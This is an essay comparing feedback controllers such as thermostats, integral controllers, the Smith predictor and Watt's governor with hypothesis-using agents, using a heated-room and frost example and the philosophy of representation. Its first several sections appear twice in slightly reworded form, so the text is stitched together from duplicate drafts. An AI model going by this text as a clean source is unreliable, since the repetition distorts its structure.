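# Feedback controllers and goal-directed agents: a difference in kind or in degree?

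## What a feedback controller does and what a hypothesis-using agent does

A feedback controller senses a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to shrink the gap. The household thermostat is the usual example, and a car's cruise control and the reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light work on the same principle. A hypothesis-using agent chooses an action by working out what would follow from it under one or more hypotheses. A hypothesis here is a representation of a way the world might be. It has rivals and yields predictions, and the agent can revise it in light of evidence and consult it without acting on it. A person who reads the forecast and then decides whether to carry an umbrella is a hypothesis-using agent. On one view, such an agent is a fast and elaborate thermostat, while on the other it does something that no thermostat does, however elaborate.

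*The Things We Do* traces the first documented feedback device to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, whose water clock needed a vessel that stayed at a constant level while it drained. The idea that such devices might help explain purpose is much more recent. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, gave an early and influential version of it. They counted a target-seeking torpedo as intrinsically purposeful because the "margin of error" between its position and its goal governs what it does next. They put the torpedo, the amoeba and the hunting cat into a single classification. Comparing a feedback controller with a planner in a heated room makes it easier to judge whether the planner belongs there too.

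### The room under feedback

For example, a room might lose 0.1 degrees an hour for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. The target temperature, called the set point, is 20 degrees. The error is the set point minus the sensor's reading. In proportional control, the simplest scheme, the heater's output is the error multiplied by a constant, k, called the gain. With k = 0.9, an error of one degree makes the heater add 0.9 degrees an hour.

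Suppose it is 0 degrees outside and 15 in the room, and the target is 20. The error is 5, so the heater adds 4.5 degrees an hour while the walls lose 1.5, and the room warms at 3 degrees an hour. At 17, the heater adds 2.7 and the walls lose 1.7, so the warming slows to 1 degree an hour. At 18, the heater adds 1.8 and the walls lose 1.8, so the temperature stops rising two degrees short of the target. If someone brought in a stove and warmed the room to 20, the error would be zero and the heater would add nothing. Once the stove was removed, the room would cool back to 18.

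In general, writing T for the room and T_out for the outside air, the temperature changes at the rate

k × (20 − T) − 0.1 × (T − T_out)

and it settles where that rate is zero:

T = (20k + 0.1 × T_out) / (k + 0.1)

A colder night is a disturbance, meaning anything outside the controller that pushes the controlled quantity off its set point. When it is −10 outside, the room with k = 0.9 settles at 17.0. With the gain raised to 9.9, the room settles at 19.8 when it is 0 outside and at 19.7 when it is −10, still below the set point. A proportional heater runs only when there is some error, and a higher gain only lets a smaller error produce the same heat.

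The gain also has an upper limit in practice. In theory, the room described here would remain stable at any value of k because it has a single store of heat, but real heaters and sensors respond late. In their standard textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) analyse a process with three successive lags. Raising the gain from 1 to 2 to 5 reduces the error from 50 to 33 to 17 per cent of the requested change but increases the oscillation, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

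One fix is to add a fixed amount of heat to the proportional term. At 20 degrees, the room loses two degrees an hour when it is 0 outside, so adding enough heat to replace that loss makes it settle at 20. On the colder night it settles at 19, because the added heat was chosen for milder weather. Åström and Murray mention that operators of early controllers adjusted this amount by hand. Choosing it in advance requires exact knowledge of how the process responds, which engineers usually lack.

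The better remedy is integral action. The controller keeps a running total of past error, in degree-hours, and adds heat in proportion to both that total and the present error. As Boyd explains in the lecture slides *Integral action*, a constant error produces a constant correction from a proportional controller but a growing one from a controller with an integral term. The growing correction prevents the room from settling at the wrong temperature. Suppose the integral gain is 0.25 and the room has come to rest at 19. The total would rise by one degree-hour every hour, so the heater would work harder every hour and the room could not stay at rest. The total stops growing only at 20. The argument assumes that a steady state exists, but not that the room is linear or that its properties stay fixed, and Åström and Murray prove the result in this general form. If the integral gain is too small,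 the room approaches its target slowly. In a system with lags, too large a gain makes the temperature oscillate and can make the system unstable.

| Controller | Settles at, 0 outside | Settles at, −10 outside |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, k = 0.9 | 18.0 | 17.0 |
| Proportional, k = 0.9, plus a fixed 2 degrees an hour | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Proportional, k = 9.9 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Proportional, k = 0.9, plus integral action | 20.0 | 20.0 |

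What does the controller contain once it has done this? On the milder night the running total comes to rest at 8 degree-hours, which at a gain of 0.25 supplies the 2 degrees an hour that the room loses. On the colder night it comes to rest at 12, which supplies 3. So the stored number does follow the weather, after a fashion. But open a window on the milder night, so that the room loses 0.15 degrees an hour for each degree of difference instead of 0.1, and the total again comes to rest at 12. Frost and an open window leave the same trace. Nothing in the device separates them, and the device has no use for the separation, since the remedy is the same heat either way. It corrects the cooling without ever registering why the room cooled. (Whether a stored total of this sort amounts to a model of the weather turns on definitions of "model" that are themselves in dispute.)

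Whoever installed the thermostat holds most of the knowledge that the arrangement embodies. That person knew that the heater warms the room; if the same loop were wired in reverse, it would drive the temperature away from 20. *Selection vs Control*, an essay that classifies systems ranging from bottle caps to agents, describes a thermostat as a sensor, an actuator and a rule for correcting errors. It notes that more complex systems of this type need not represent even the target in any one place.

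Controllers this simple can do much of what people want from control without making any predictions. Åström and Murray cite a survey of controllers on more than a hundred boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, in which 94.4 per cent used exactly this combination of proportional and integral terms. These units are fairly steady processes with good sensors, so the figure does not show how well the method would work elsewhere.

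### The same room, with frost possible tonight

Now suppose the room is at 20 and the evening is still mild. The water pipes run through an outer wall that takes hours to warm, and the room's sensor does not measure the wall's temperature. The forecast probability of frost tonight is 0.3. If frost comes and the wall is cold, the pipes burst, at a cost of 10. Warming the wall beforehand costs 2 and, we assume, protects the pipes completely.

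A hypothesis-using agent considers two possible nights, one with frost and one without, and two actions, preheating and waiting. Preheating costs 2 on either night, while waiting costs 10 if there is frost and nothing otherwise. An action's expected cost is the sum of its costs on each possible night, each multiplied by the probability of that night. If the probability of frost is 0.3, waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. Preheating has an expected cost of 2, so the agent preheats.

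The plain controller reads a temperature of 20, finds an error of zero and adds no heat. A controller with integral action keeps supplying the heat that has been holding the room steady, but adds no more. Neither has malfunctioned, because the room is at the right temperature and the event that would cause trouble has not happened. In seven cases out of ten it will not happen. Over ten such evenings, the agent spends a total of 20 on preheating, which turns out to be unnecessary on about seven of them. Waiting would have cost about 30 over the same ten evenings.

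The sum can also change when no thermometer reading does. If a later forecast lowers the probability of frost to 0.1, waiting has an expected cost of 1 and the agent leaves the wall alone. If the forecast stays at 0.3 but the owner drains half the pipes, so that a burst would cost 5, waiting has an expected cost of 1.5 and the agent again leaves the wall alone.

Some controllers also act early, so looking ahead does not by itself distinguish the agent from the controller. Many controllers have a third term, derivative action, which responds to how fast the error is changing. Åström and Murray show that the proportional and derivative terms together amount to acting on a forecast of the error, made by extending its present trend in a straight line. Suppose the outside air drops suddenly from 0 to −10 degrees while the room is at 20, and the room begins to cool at one degree an hour. With a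 look-ahead of half an hour, the controller at once acts as if the error were 0.5, though it is still zero. This modest form of prediction works only after the temperature has begun to fall, and on the mild evening there is no trend to extend.

A heater controlled by an outdoor thermometer can act before the room's temperature changes. Suppose it supplies 0.1 degrees of warming an hour for each degree the outside air is below 20. If that figure is right for the room, the room stays at 20 through any change of weather. The device responds to the outdoor temperature, which is the disturbance, whereas a thermostat responds to the effect of that temperature on the room. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, bases his general account of regulation on a similar arrangement, in which the regulator receives information from the source of disturbance and uses it to block the effect before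 it reaches the outcome. Acting before an error occurs therefore does not prove that a system uses hypotheses.

In the frost case, no sensor, indoors or out, has yet registered anything to respond to. The agent considers two possible versions of the night, one of which will never happen, and weighs an action that it then does not take. I can find no corresponding step in any of the loops above, though a defender of the richer-thermostat view will answer that those loops are very small.

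## What a feedback controller does and what a hypothesis-using agent does

A feedback controller senses a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to shrink the gap. The household thermostat is the usual example, but a car's cruise control and the reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light work the same way. A hypothesis-using agent chooses an action by working out what would follow from it under one or more hypotheses. A hypothesis here is a representation of how the world might be. It has rivals, it yields predictions, evidence can revise it, and the system can consult it without acting on it. Someone who reads the forecast and then decides whether to carry an umbrella is an example of such an agent. One view holds that a hypothesis-using agent is a faster and more elaborate feedback controller, while another holds that it does something no feedback controller does, however elaborate.

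*The Things We Do* traces the first documented feedback device to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, whose water clock needed a vessel whose water level stayed constant while it drained. The idea that such devices might help explain purpose is much more recent. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) counted a target-seeking torpedo as intrinsically purposeful because the "margin of error" between its position and its goal governs what it does next. They put the torpedo, the amoeba and the hunting cat into a single classification. Comparing how a feedback controller and a planner would each heat a room makes it easier to judge whether the planner belongs there too.

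### The room under feedback

In this example, a room loses 0.1 degrees an hour for each degree it is warmer than the outside air. The target temperature, 20 degrees, is the set point. The error is the set point minus the temperature the sensor reads. In the simplest scheme, proportional control, the heater's output is proportional to the error, and the constant of proportionality, k, is the gain. With k = 0.9, the heater adds 0.9 degrees an hour when the error is one degree.

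Suppose it is 0 degrees outside and the room is at 15. The error is 5, so the heater adds 4.5 degrees an hour while the walls lose 1.5, and the room warms at 3 degrees an hour. At 17, the heater adds 2.7 and the walls lose 1.7, so the room warms at only 1 degree an hour. At 18, the heater adds 1.8 and the walls lose 1.8, so the temperature stays there, two degrees below the target of 20. If someone brought in a stove and warmed the room to 20, the error would be zero and the heater would add nothing. Once the stove was removed, the room would cool back to 18.

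In general, writing T for the room and T_out for the outside air, the temperature changes at the rate

k × (20 − T) − 0.1 × (T − T_out)

and it settles where that rate is zero:

T = (20k + 0.1 × T_out) / (k + 0.1)

A colder night is a disturbance, meaning anything outside the controller that pushes the controlled quantity off its set point. At −10 outside, the room with k = 0.9 settles at 17.0. With the gain raised to 9.9, the room settles at 19.8 when it is 0 outside and at 19.7 when it is −10. It still never reaches the set point, because a proportional heater needs some error to run, and a higher gain only reduces the error it needs.

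The gain also cannot be raised indefinitely. In theory, the room described here would be stable at any value of k because it has a single store of heat, but real heaters and sensors respond late. Åström and Murray (2020) analyse a process with three successive lags in their control textbook, *Feedback Systems*. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50, 33 and 17 per cent of the requested change, with increasing oscillation, and the system becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

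One fix is to add a fixed amount of heat on top of the proportional term. When it is 20 degrees inside and 0 outside, the room loses two degrees an hour, so adding heat at that rate makes it settle at 20. On the colder night the room settles at 19, because the added heat was set for milder weather. Åström and Murray report that operators of early controllers adjusted this amount by hand. Choosing it in advance requires exact knowledge of how the process responds, which engineers usually lack.

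The better cure is integral action. The controller keeps a running total of past error, in degree-hours, and adds heat in proportion to both that total and the present error. Boyd's lecture slides, *Integral action*, explain that a constant error produces a constant correction from a proportional controller and a growing one from a controller with an integral term. Suppose the gain on the total is 0.25 and the room has come to rest at 19. The total would rise by one degree-hour every hour and the heater would work harder every hour, so the room could not stay at rest. The total stops growing only at 20. The argument holds only if a steady state exists, but the room need not be linear and its properties need not stay fixed. Åström and Murray prove the result in this general form. If the integral gain is too small, the room reaches its target slowly, and if it is too large in a system with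 lags, the temperature can oscillate or even become unstable.

| Controller | Settles at, 0 outside | Settles at, −10 outside |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, k = 0.9 | 18.0 | 17.0 |
| Proportional, k = 0.9, plus a fixed 2 degrees an hour | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Proportional, k = 9.9 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Proportional, k = 0.9, plus integral action | 20.0 | 20.0 |

What does the controller contain once it has done this? On the milder night the running total comes to rest at 8 degree-hours, which at a gain of 0.25 supplies the 2 degrees an hour that the room loses. On the colder night it comes to rest at 12, which supplies 3. So the stored number does follow the weather, after a fashion. But open a window on the milder night, so that the room loses 0.15 degrees an hour for each degree of difference instead of 0.1, and the total again comes to rest at 12. Frost and an open window leave the same trace.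 Nothing in the device separates them, and the remedy is the same heat either way. The controller corrects the cooling and never learns why the room cooled. (Whether a stored total of this sort amounts to a model of the weather turns on definitions of "model" that are themselves in dispute.)

Whoever installed the thermostat has most of the knowledge behind the arrangement. That person knew that the heater heats; if the same loop were wired in reverse, it would drive the room away from 20. Even the target may not be stored in a definite place in the device. *Selection vs Control*, an essay that sorts systems from bottle caps up to agents, describes a thermostat as a sensor, an actuator and a policy of correcting whatever is off. It adds that more tangled systems of this type need not represent the target in any one place.

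A controller this simple can still be effective. Åström and Murray cite a survey of controllers on more than a hundred boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, in which 94.4 per cent used this combination of proportional and integral terms, which makes no predictions. Running a boiler is a narrow task, so the figure is weak evidence about other settings, but much of what people want from control evidently doesn't require prediction.

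### The same room, with frost possible tonight

Now suppose the room is at 20 and the evening is still mild. The water pipes run through an outer wall that takes hours to warm, and the room's sensor does not measure the wall's temperature. The forecast probability of frost tonight is 0.3. If frost comes and the wall is cold, the pipes burst, at a cost of 10. Warming the wall beforehand costs 2, and we assume for simplicity that it protects the pipes completely.

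A hypothesis-using agent considers two possible nights, one with frost and one without, and two actions, preheating and waiting. Preheating costs 2 on either night. Waiting costs 10 if there is frost and nothing otherwise. The expected cost of an action is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its cost. With a 0.3 probability of frost, waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. Preheating has an expected cost of 2, so the agent preheats.

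The plain controller reads 20, registers no error and does nothing. A controller with integral action keeps supplying the heat that has been holding the room steady, but no more. Neither has malfunctioned, since the temperature is where it should be. The agent has acted on an error that has not occurred and, in seven cases out of ten, will not occur. Over ten such evenings it spends 20 on preheating, which turns out to be unnecessary on about seven of them, but waiting would have cost about 30.

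The result of the sum can also change when no thermometer reading does. If a later forecast lowers the probability of frost to 0.1, waiting has an expected cost of 1 and the agent leaves the wall alone. If the forecast stays at 0.3 but the owner drains half the pipes, so that a burst would cost 5, waiting has an expected cost of 1.5 and the agent again leaves the wall alone.

Looking ahead does not fully distinguish the agent from the controller, because some controllers also act early. Many have a third term, derivative action, which responds to how fast the error is changing. Åström and Murray show that the proportional and derivative terms together act on a forecast of the error, made by extending its present trend in a straight line. Suppose integral action is holding the room at 20 when the outside air drops suddenly from 0 to −10, and the room begins to cool at one degree an hour. With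 a look-ahead of half an hour, these two terms immediately respond as if the error were 0.5, though it is still zero. This modest form of prediction works only once the room has begun to cool, and on the mild evening there is no trend to extend.

A heater controlled by an outdoor thermometer can respond to cold weather before the room cools, whereas a thermostat has to wait for the room's temperature to change. Suppose the heater supplies 0.1 degrees an hour for each degree by which the outside air is below 20. If 0.1 is the right figure for the room, a room that starts at 20 stays there through any cold spell. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, bases his general account of regulation on a similar arrangement, in which the regulator receives information from the source of the disturbance and uses it to block the effect before it reaches the outcome. Acting before an error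 occurs therefore does not show that a system uses hypotheses.

In the frost case, moreover, no thermometer, indoors or out, has yet registered anything to respond to. The agent considers together two incompatible possibilities for the night, one of which will never happen, and weighs an action that it then does not take. None of the loops above has a step like this, though a defender of the richer-thermostat view can fairly answer that those loops are very small.

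### "In kind" and "in degree"

Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked predictive behaviour by order. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it without extrapolating. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to foresee two paths, and using a sling or a bow requires a still higher order. They thought it possible that part of the break in behaviour between humans and other mammals lies in the order of prediction each can reach. On that view, the frost agent belongs some way up the same scale as the cat. But using a single scale assumes that each order adds more of the same thing, and whether it does is the question in dispute.

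In *Intellect*, the philosopher Mortimer Adler (2020) gives the usual definitions while arguing about humans and other animals. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as a long runway and a short one do. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. Ice, water and steam differ in kind, since only ice can be walked on, but the cause is the motion of their molecules, which varies by degree. Adler calls such a difference in kind superficial. He calls a difference in kind radical when no underlying difference in degree explains it. He gives no example of a radical difference below the level of human beings, because he is fairly confident that someone would find an underlying difference in degree.

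Adler had defended the same scheme in a 1967 book, and Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, found two weaknesses in it. First, even a small difference can be a difference in kind, since a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Second, any two things seem to differ radically in kind, because each physical object has a position that nothing else occupies and no threshold explains that. She suggested restricting the properties that count, but suspected that the verdict would then depend on the description chosen. For example, a single molecule has no temperature, but only because the concept is not defined for single molecules.

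The properties that matter for controllers and agents are their components and operations. Two systems differ in degree if increasing quantities such as speed, memory or the number of loops would turn one into the other, and in kind if one has a component or operation that no adjustment of the other's quantities would supply.

The room example shows that whether a difference is one of degree depends on which quantities are allowed to vary. Raising the gain k from 0.9 to 9.9 is plainly a change of degree. Integral action is harder to classify. When it is colder than 20 outside, no finite gain brings the room to 20 under proportional control. Integral action adds a running total, an operation the proportional controller lacks, and that looks like a difference in kind. But a running total is a single cell of memory, so if memory is one of the quantities that may grow, the difference is one of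 degree. Economos's worry about descriptions applies directly here, and it also means the richer-thermostat view can't be established so easily. Given enough memory and speed, a computer can run any planner, but the memory has to hold the right program, and the two sides disagree about whether that program is just more feedback.

Three questions get conflated here. Is choosing by hypotheses a distinct technique, with an operation that feedback loops lack? Is it only better control, which could be built by stacking enough feedback loops in the right way? And is it dispensable, meaning that a general decision procedure could do as well without hypotheses? The answers are partly independent. Hypothesis use could be a distinct technique and still be dispensable, if some other method reached equally good decisions. It could also be indispensable even if it is only stacked feedback, provided that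 every sufficiently capable stack ended up containing it. The answers to the first two questions could even both be yes, if the difference is what Adler calls a superficial difference in kind, where a new operation appears once some quantity passes a threshold, as steam appears when water reaches its boiling point.

Claims about mechanism, behaviour and explanation should also be kept separate. Two systems differ in mechanism if their internal parts and operations differ, in behaviour if they do different things in the same circumstances, and in explanation if an observer needs different terms to account for what they do.

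An installer could do the frost calculation once, find that preheating pays whenever the probability of frost exceeds 0.2, and fit a relay that warms the wall whenever the published forecast is above that figure. As long as the costs stay the same, the relay and the agent act alike every evening, though only the agent compares the costs of two possible nights. Ashby describes a more extreme case, with a heavy wheel driven through a spring and slowed by liquid, and an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With suitable values, the two give identical outputs for every sequence of inputs, so no number of tests could tell them apart if their works were covered. Identical behaviour therefore doesn't show that two systems have the same mechanism. If the owner drains half the pipes, the relay still preheats at a forecast of 0.3 and the agent does not, but this shows only that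 they differ somewhere inside, and two controllers can also behave differently merely because their gains differ.

Explanation is looser still. Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and their method deliberately leaves out internal organisation. They found the same categories adequate for machines and organisms, but granted that a study of structure "reveals deep differences". Ashby points out that the same behaviour can be described in very different ways. A searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles, but it also keeps its angle to the aircraft constant at zero. One can likewise describe the frost agent as a controller whose set point is zero and whose error is the expected cost of its present course minus that of the best one available. When the wall is cold, that error is 1, and preheating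 removes it. This description is accurate, but no instrument in the house measures that error. It exists as a signal only after something has calculated what each action would cost on each of the two nights. A defender of the richer-thermostat view has to show that further loops could do that calculation.

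## What counts as a model and what counts as a hypothesis

Some people would call an integral controller's running total a model of the weather, while others would say the controller contains no model at all. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on exactly how the device works, so we have to define "model" before deciding whether the controller contains one.

Richard Kennaway took the strict side in 2009, in an online debate about rationality. He wrote that nearly all newcomers to control theory assume a device can hold a quantity steady only if it contains a model of the process, measures the disturbances and predicts the effects of its own actions. He argued that some controllers do all of these things, but control doesn't require any of them. This seems to conflict with a well-known theorem about good regulators. A cruise control senses only the car's speed, not the hill,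 the headwind or the weight of the passengers. On a descent too steep for it to hold the speed, it keeps applying the same rule.

Kennaway had also written a simulation of a six-legged robot that walked over rough ground to collect food. The robot ran on 44 proportional controllers, with no representation of the ground ahead and no model of anything except its own geometry. People who watched it walk around a hill still thought that it had planned the route.

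### Three definitions of a model

For Kennaway, a model is a set of signals inside a system that relate to one another as the corresponding properties of the outside world do. The Smith predictor, a controller for processes that respond late, contains one. Suppose the heater is in the cellar and its warmth takes half an hour to reach the room. A plain controller with a high gain would go on adding heat throughout that half hour, and the room would overshoot. A Smith predictor also runs a simulation of the room, driven by the same commands that it sends to the heater. One copy of the simulation includes the half-hour delay and another leaves it out. The controller then acts on

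simulated temperature without the delay + (sensor reading − simulated temperature with the delay)

If the sensor and the delayed copy both read 18, and the undelayed copy reads 19.5 because heat is already on its way, the controller acts on 19.5 and responds to an error of 0.5 instead of 2. If a draught has meanwhile cooled the real room to 17, the term in brackets is −1 and the controller acts on 18.5. In the simulation, as in the house, heating raises the temperature and a warmer room loses heat faster.

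A thermostat has nothing like this. Kennaway allowed that one could call the bend of its metal strip a model of the temperature, but only a trivial one, with a single variable and no structure. Another participant compared this to counting a straight line as a conic section. A thermometer contains the same trivial model but controls nothing. Unlike the thermometer, the thermostat has a rule that turns the heat on below one temperature and off above another, and that rule doesn't correspond to anything outside the thermostat. This is a good argument against explaining control by the temperature reading alone. The reading is still necessary, since a thermostat without a sensor would control nothing either.

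The participant SilasBarta proposed a looser definition, under which a controller has a model of its environment if and only if there is mutual information between the two. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing shortens the description of another. By this definition, a thermostat has a model if its sensor counts as part of the thermostat. The integral controller also has a model, and we can calculate how good it is. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of night: mild with the window shut, frosty with the window shut, and mild with the window open. Identifying the night takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The controller's running total settles at 8 on the first kind of night and at 12 on the other two, so a total of 12 leaves one bit of uncertainty. This happens on two-thirds of nights, so the remaining uncertainty averages two-thirds of a bit, and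 the total carries about 0.92 bits about the night.

Defining a model as anything that carries information about something else is too broad, because almost anything qualifies. A rock on the window sill is warmer on sunny days, so it carries information about the sun. Oddly, a controller's sensor would also count less as modelling the better the controller works. Once integral action has brought the room to exactly 20 on every kind of night, the settled sensor reading is always 20, and a constant carries no information about anything.

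Vladimir Nesov thought the dispute couldn't be settled until its terms were clearer. He argued that any property people find in a system belongs to their interpretation of it, and that calling something a model means interpreting it as an interpretation of something else. Under a suitable interpretation, even a rock is a model of the universe, though a useless one. Nesov accepted that the term could be narrowed, but he objected that Kennaway hadn't said which correspondences count, or what anyone should expect to observe differently if thermostats have no models. One reply was that a person who accepts Kennaway's view stops expecting to find a computer inside every mechanism that behaves in a complicated way. Another reply proposed that an engineer could open the device and check whether it contains independent counterparts for independent things outside it. The running total fails this test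 because frost and an open window produce the same number.

| | Kennaway: inner relations match outer ones | SilasBarta: mutual information | Nesov: someone can interpret it as a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | Yes, if the sun warms it | Yes |
| Thermometer | Only trivially | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | Only trivially | Yes, counting its sensor | Yes |
| Smith predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

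Only Kennaway's definition separates the Smith predictor from the rest, and it does so only if something other than an interpreter's choice determines which signals correspond to which outside things. As Egan points out in *How to think about mental content*, mappings are easy to find. Kennaway appeals to the designer's intention, since he speaks of signals "designed" to relate as outside things do. The way the device uses its signals is a better basis for the correspondence. A Smith predictor subtracts a simulated temperature from a sensor reading, and that subtraction helps to control the room only if both numbers concern the temperature of the same room. A rock performs no operation that would favour one interpretation over another.

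### The designer's share

Everyone in the debate agreed that whoever designs a thermostat has a model of the room. One critic of Kennaway concluded that the thermostat succeeds because of its designer's reasoning, just as instructions that someone follows blindly succeed because of the reasoning of the person who worked them out. The critic added that a sensible person in a familiar situation can do what worked before without recalculating and still be behaving sensibly. On this view, the thermostat stores a conclusion that its designer reached. Another participant argued similarly that an engineer who tunes a plain controller during installation does by hand what an adaptive controller does automatically.

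Kennaway answered that once we know what is in the controller now, knowing how it got there adds nothing to an account of what it will do. He pointed out that inventors can be wrong about how their own inventions work, and that "reproductive fitness" may explain why mammals regulate their temperature without explaining how they do it.

Kennaway and the critic disagreed partly about a word, and a third participant thought they disagreed about nothing else. Kennaway accepted the critic's final claim, that some process for handling evidence, such as a designer or evolution, explains why the controllers we come across tend to suit their surroundings. But whether a thermostat uses hypotheses is a different question, and Kennaway's answer is the one that addresses it. The frost relay contains only the result of the sum, which its installer could redo when the costs change.

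The critic has a point about whether hypotheses are dispensable. Thermostats show that control can run without reasoning, but people reasoned in order to build them. Evolved reflexes are better evidence that hypotheses are dispensable, because the critic granted that evolution has no deeper model of the world than the record of which genes did well. The lack of a deeper model makes evolution very slow.

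### Does the Watt governor represent speed?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about an older machine, James Watt's governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two hinged arms with a metal ball on each. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary computational governor that would repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate an adjustment to the valve. Watt's machine has no such steps, and van Gelder denied that any part of it represents the engine's speed. According to Tonneau, he suggested that cognition is more like a dynamical system without representations than like a digital computer.

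William Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the angle of the arms does represent the speed. Both philosophers took a representation to be something that stands in for something else. Bechtel quotes the cognitive scientist Allen Newell's definition, under which X designates Y for a process P if, when P takes X as input, P's behaviour depends on Y. In the governor, X is the arm angle, Y is the engine's speed and P is the linkage that moves the valve. The speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert it into a form that could. This account requires a user as well as a signal. In a thermostat, the user is the switch that responds to the temperature reading, but a thermometer on the wall has no user until someone reads it.

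Van Gelder's first objection was that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that these explanations already describe the arms as registering the speed for the valve, so they can omit the word. Van Gelder also pointed out that correlation isn't enough for representation, and Bechtel agrees, which is why he also requires a user of the representation. Van Gelder then questioned the correlation itself, because the arms lag behind the engine's speed except when it is running steadily, yet they move the valve the whole time. Bechtel replies that the arms are then slightly misrepresenting the speed, as representations can. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which a radiation detector that has only ever given false alarms still represents leaks because that is its function.

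Van Gelder thought his deepest objection was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle for the notion of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why a thing can't stand in for something that it also helps to change. He seems right, since the sensor in any feedback loop affects what it measures and everyone still accepts that it is measuring.

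However, Bechtel's reply depends on what the arms are for. A governor that had come together by accident would run the engine just as well, but on his account it might represent nothing. This is the dispute over the designer again. Bechtel's reply is also compatible with Kennaway's claim, because a representation in Bechtel's sense requires much less than a model in Kennaway's. The arm angle can stand in for the speed even though the governor contains no set of signals whose relations match those of the engine.

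More recently, Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, has questioned the usual description of what the governor does. Textbooks and philosophers alike have credited it with holding the engine's speed constant, and it doesn't. The arms both sense the speed and set the valve, so the governor can admit more steam only if the engine is running more slowly. The proportional heater is in the same predicament. The engine's speed ω changes according to

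I × dω/dt = P₁ − P

where P₁ is the turning force from the steam, P is the opposing force from the load and I is the inertia. The speed settles only when P₁ equals P. If the mill owner attaches another loom, the engine settles at a lower speed with more steam. The fall is small, since the settled speed varies inversely with the square root of a quantity that rises with the load. (If that quantity grows by a tenth, the speed drops by just under 5 per cent.) Weinberger concludes that the governor's neglected function is to match the supply of steam to the demand.

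He also finds nothing inside the machine that corresponds to the desired speed. An integral controller, by contrast, must keep track of its target. When the engine is running steadily, the arm angle varies with the load as well as the speed. Watt fitted the arms to register speed, but the steam has to match the load, so it isn't obvious whether the valve uses the angle to track speed or load. This also matters for the debate over representation, but neither van Gelder nor Bechtel considered it.

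The governor is weak evidence for either side. Isaac argues in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation* that opponents of representation have relied too heavily on intuitions about systems this simple. Isaac suggests a better comparison is the MONIAC, a computer in which flowing water stood for money moving through a national economy. Its parts change as continuously as the governor's, but it is a model in Kennaway's sense because the flows of water relate to one another roughly as the sums of money do.

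### From a model to a hypothesis

A model becomes a hypothesis when it yields predictions, has rivals, can be revised and can be used apart from action. The rock has no model, because none of its structure corresponds to anything else. The thermometer, the thermostat and the governor have at most a trivial model, and they fail the test of **prediction** because their readings concern only the present or, with lag, the recent past. Kennaway insisted that a controller does not predict that it will work merely by working. The Smith predictor passes, since its undelayed simulation gives the temperature that the sensor will show in half an hour if nothing else disturbs the room.

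The controller that simulates a room with and without a delay has no hypotheses if hypotheses must be rivals, meaning representations that cannot both be true of the same situation. Its two simulations describe the same room, and when the sensor disagrees with them, the controller adds the difference to its prediction, whatever the cause. Suppose an engineer gives it another simulation, in which the window is open and the room loses 0.15 degrees an hour for each degree of difference between inside and outside, instead of 0.1. If the room is at 20 degrees, the outside air is at 0 and the heating adds 2 degrees an hour, the shut-window simulation stays at 20 while the open-window one falls by about half a degree in half an hour. A sensor reading of 19.5 at that point counts in favour of the open window.

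It would be equally good evidence of frost, because at 20 degrees the room loses 3 degrees an hour in either case. At 16 degrees, the room loses 2.6 degrees an hour with frost at −10 and the window shut, but 2.4 with the window open on the mild night. An agent that represents both possibilities can work out that letting the room cool would help to tell them apart. An integral controller would also end up with different totals if someone turned the set point down to 16, but it would not use the difference to identify the cause.

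**Revision** is harder to define. In one of Kennaway's exercises, a thermostat turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21, and a candle beside it keeps it 5 degrees warmer than the room. The thermostat stays between 20 and 21 degrees while the room sinks to between 15 and 16. The philosopher Fred Dretske, whom Egan quotes, thought the "capacity to get things wrong" essential to the interesting kind of representation, and on Bechtel's account the thermostat has this capacity. (John McCarthy and Daniel Dennett were willing to speak of a thermostat's beliefs, and in those terms this thermostat has a false one.) Yet the thermostat has no operation that could make it rely less on its sensor. Its constant updating, which a defender might call revision, only replaces each reading with the next, and a change in the reading doesn't count as evidence that the earlier one was mistaken.

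The controller with rival simulations can do better if it tracks each one's errors and relies on the more accurate one. A Smith predictor with a single simulation could also adjust its figure for heat loss in response to its errors. People could reasonably disagree about whether 0.1 and 0.15 would then be rivals or just successive values of one parameter.

All of these controllers lack **use detached from action**. In the governor, lifting the arms closes the valve. The Smith predictor's simulations are only slightly freer, because they always use the command that the heater is actually receiving, never an alternative. The agent in the frost example works out the consequences of waiting through a freezing night with a cold wall, and decides not to wait. Bechtel notes an argument by Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio that long-range planning needs higher-level representations than the governor's,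 because the things being planned for are absent. He leaves that argument open, but thinks that any such representations would most plausibly build on the low-level kind.

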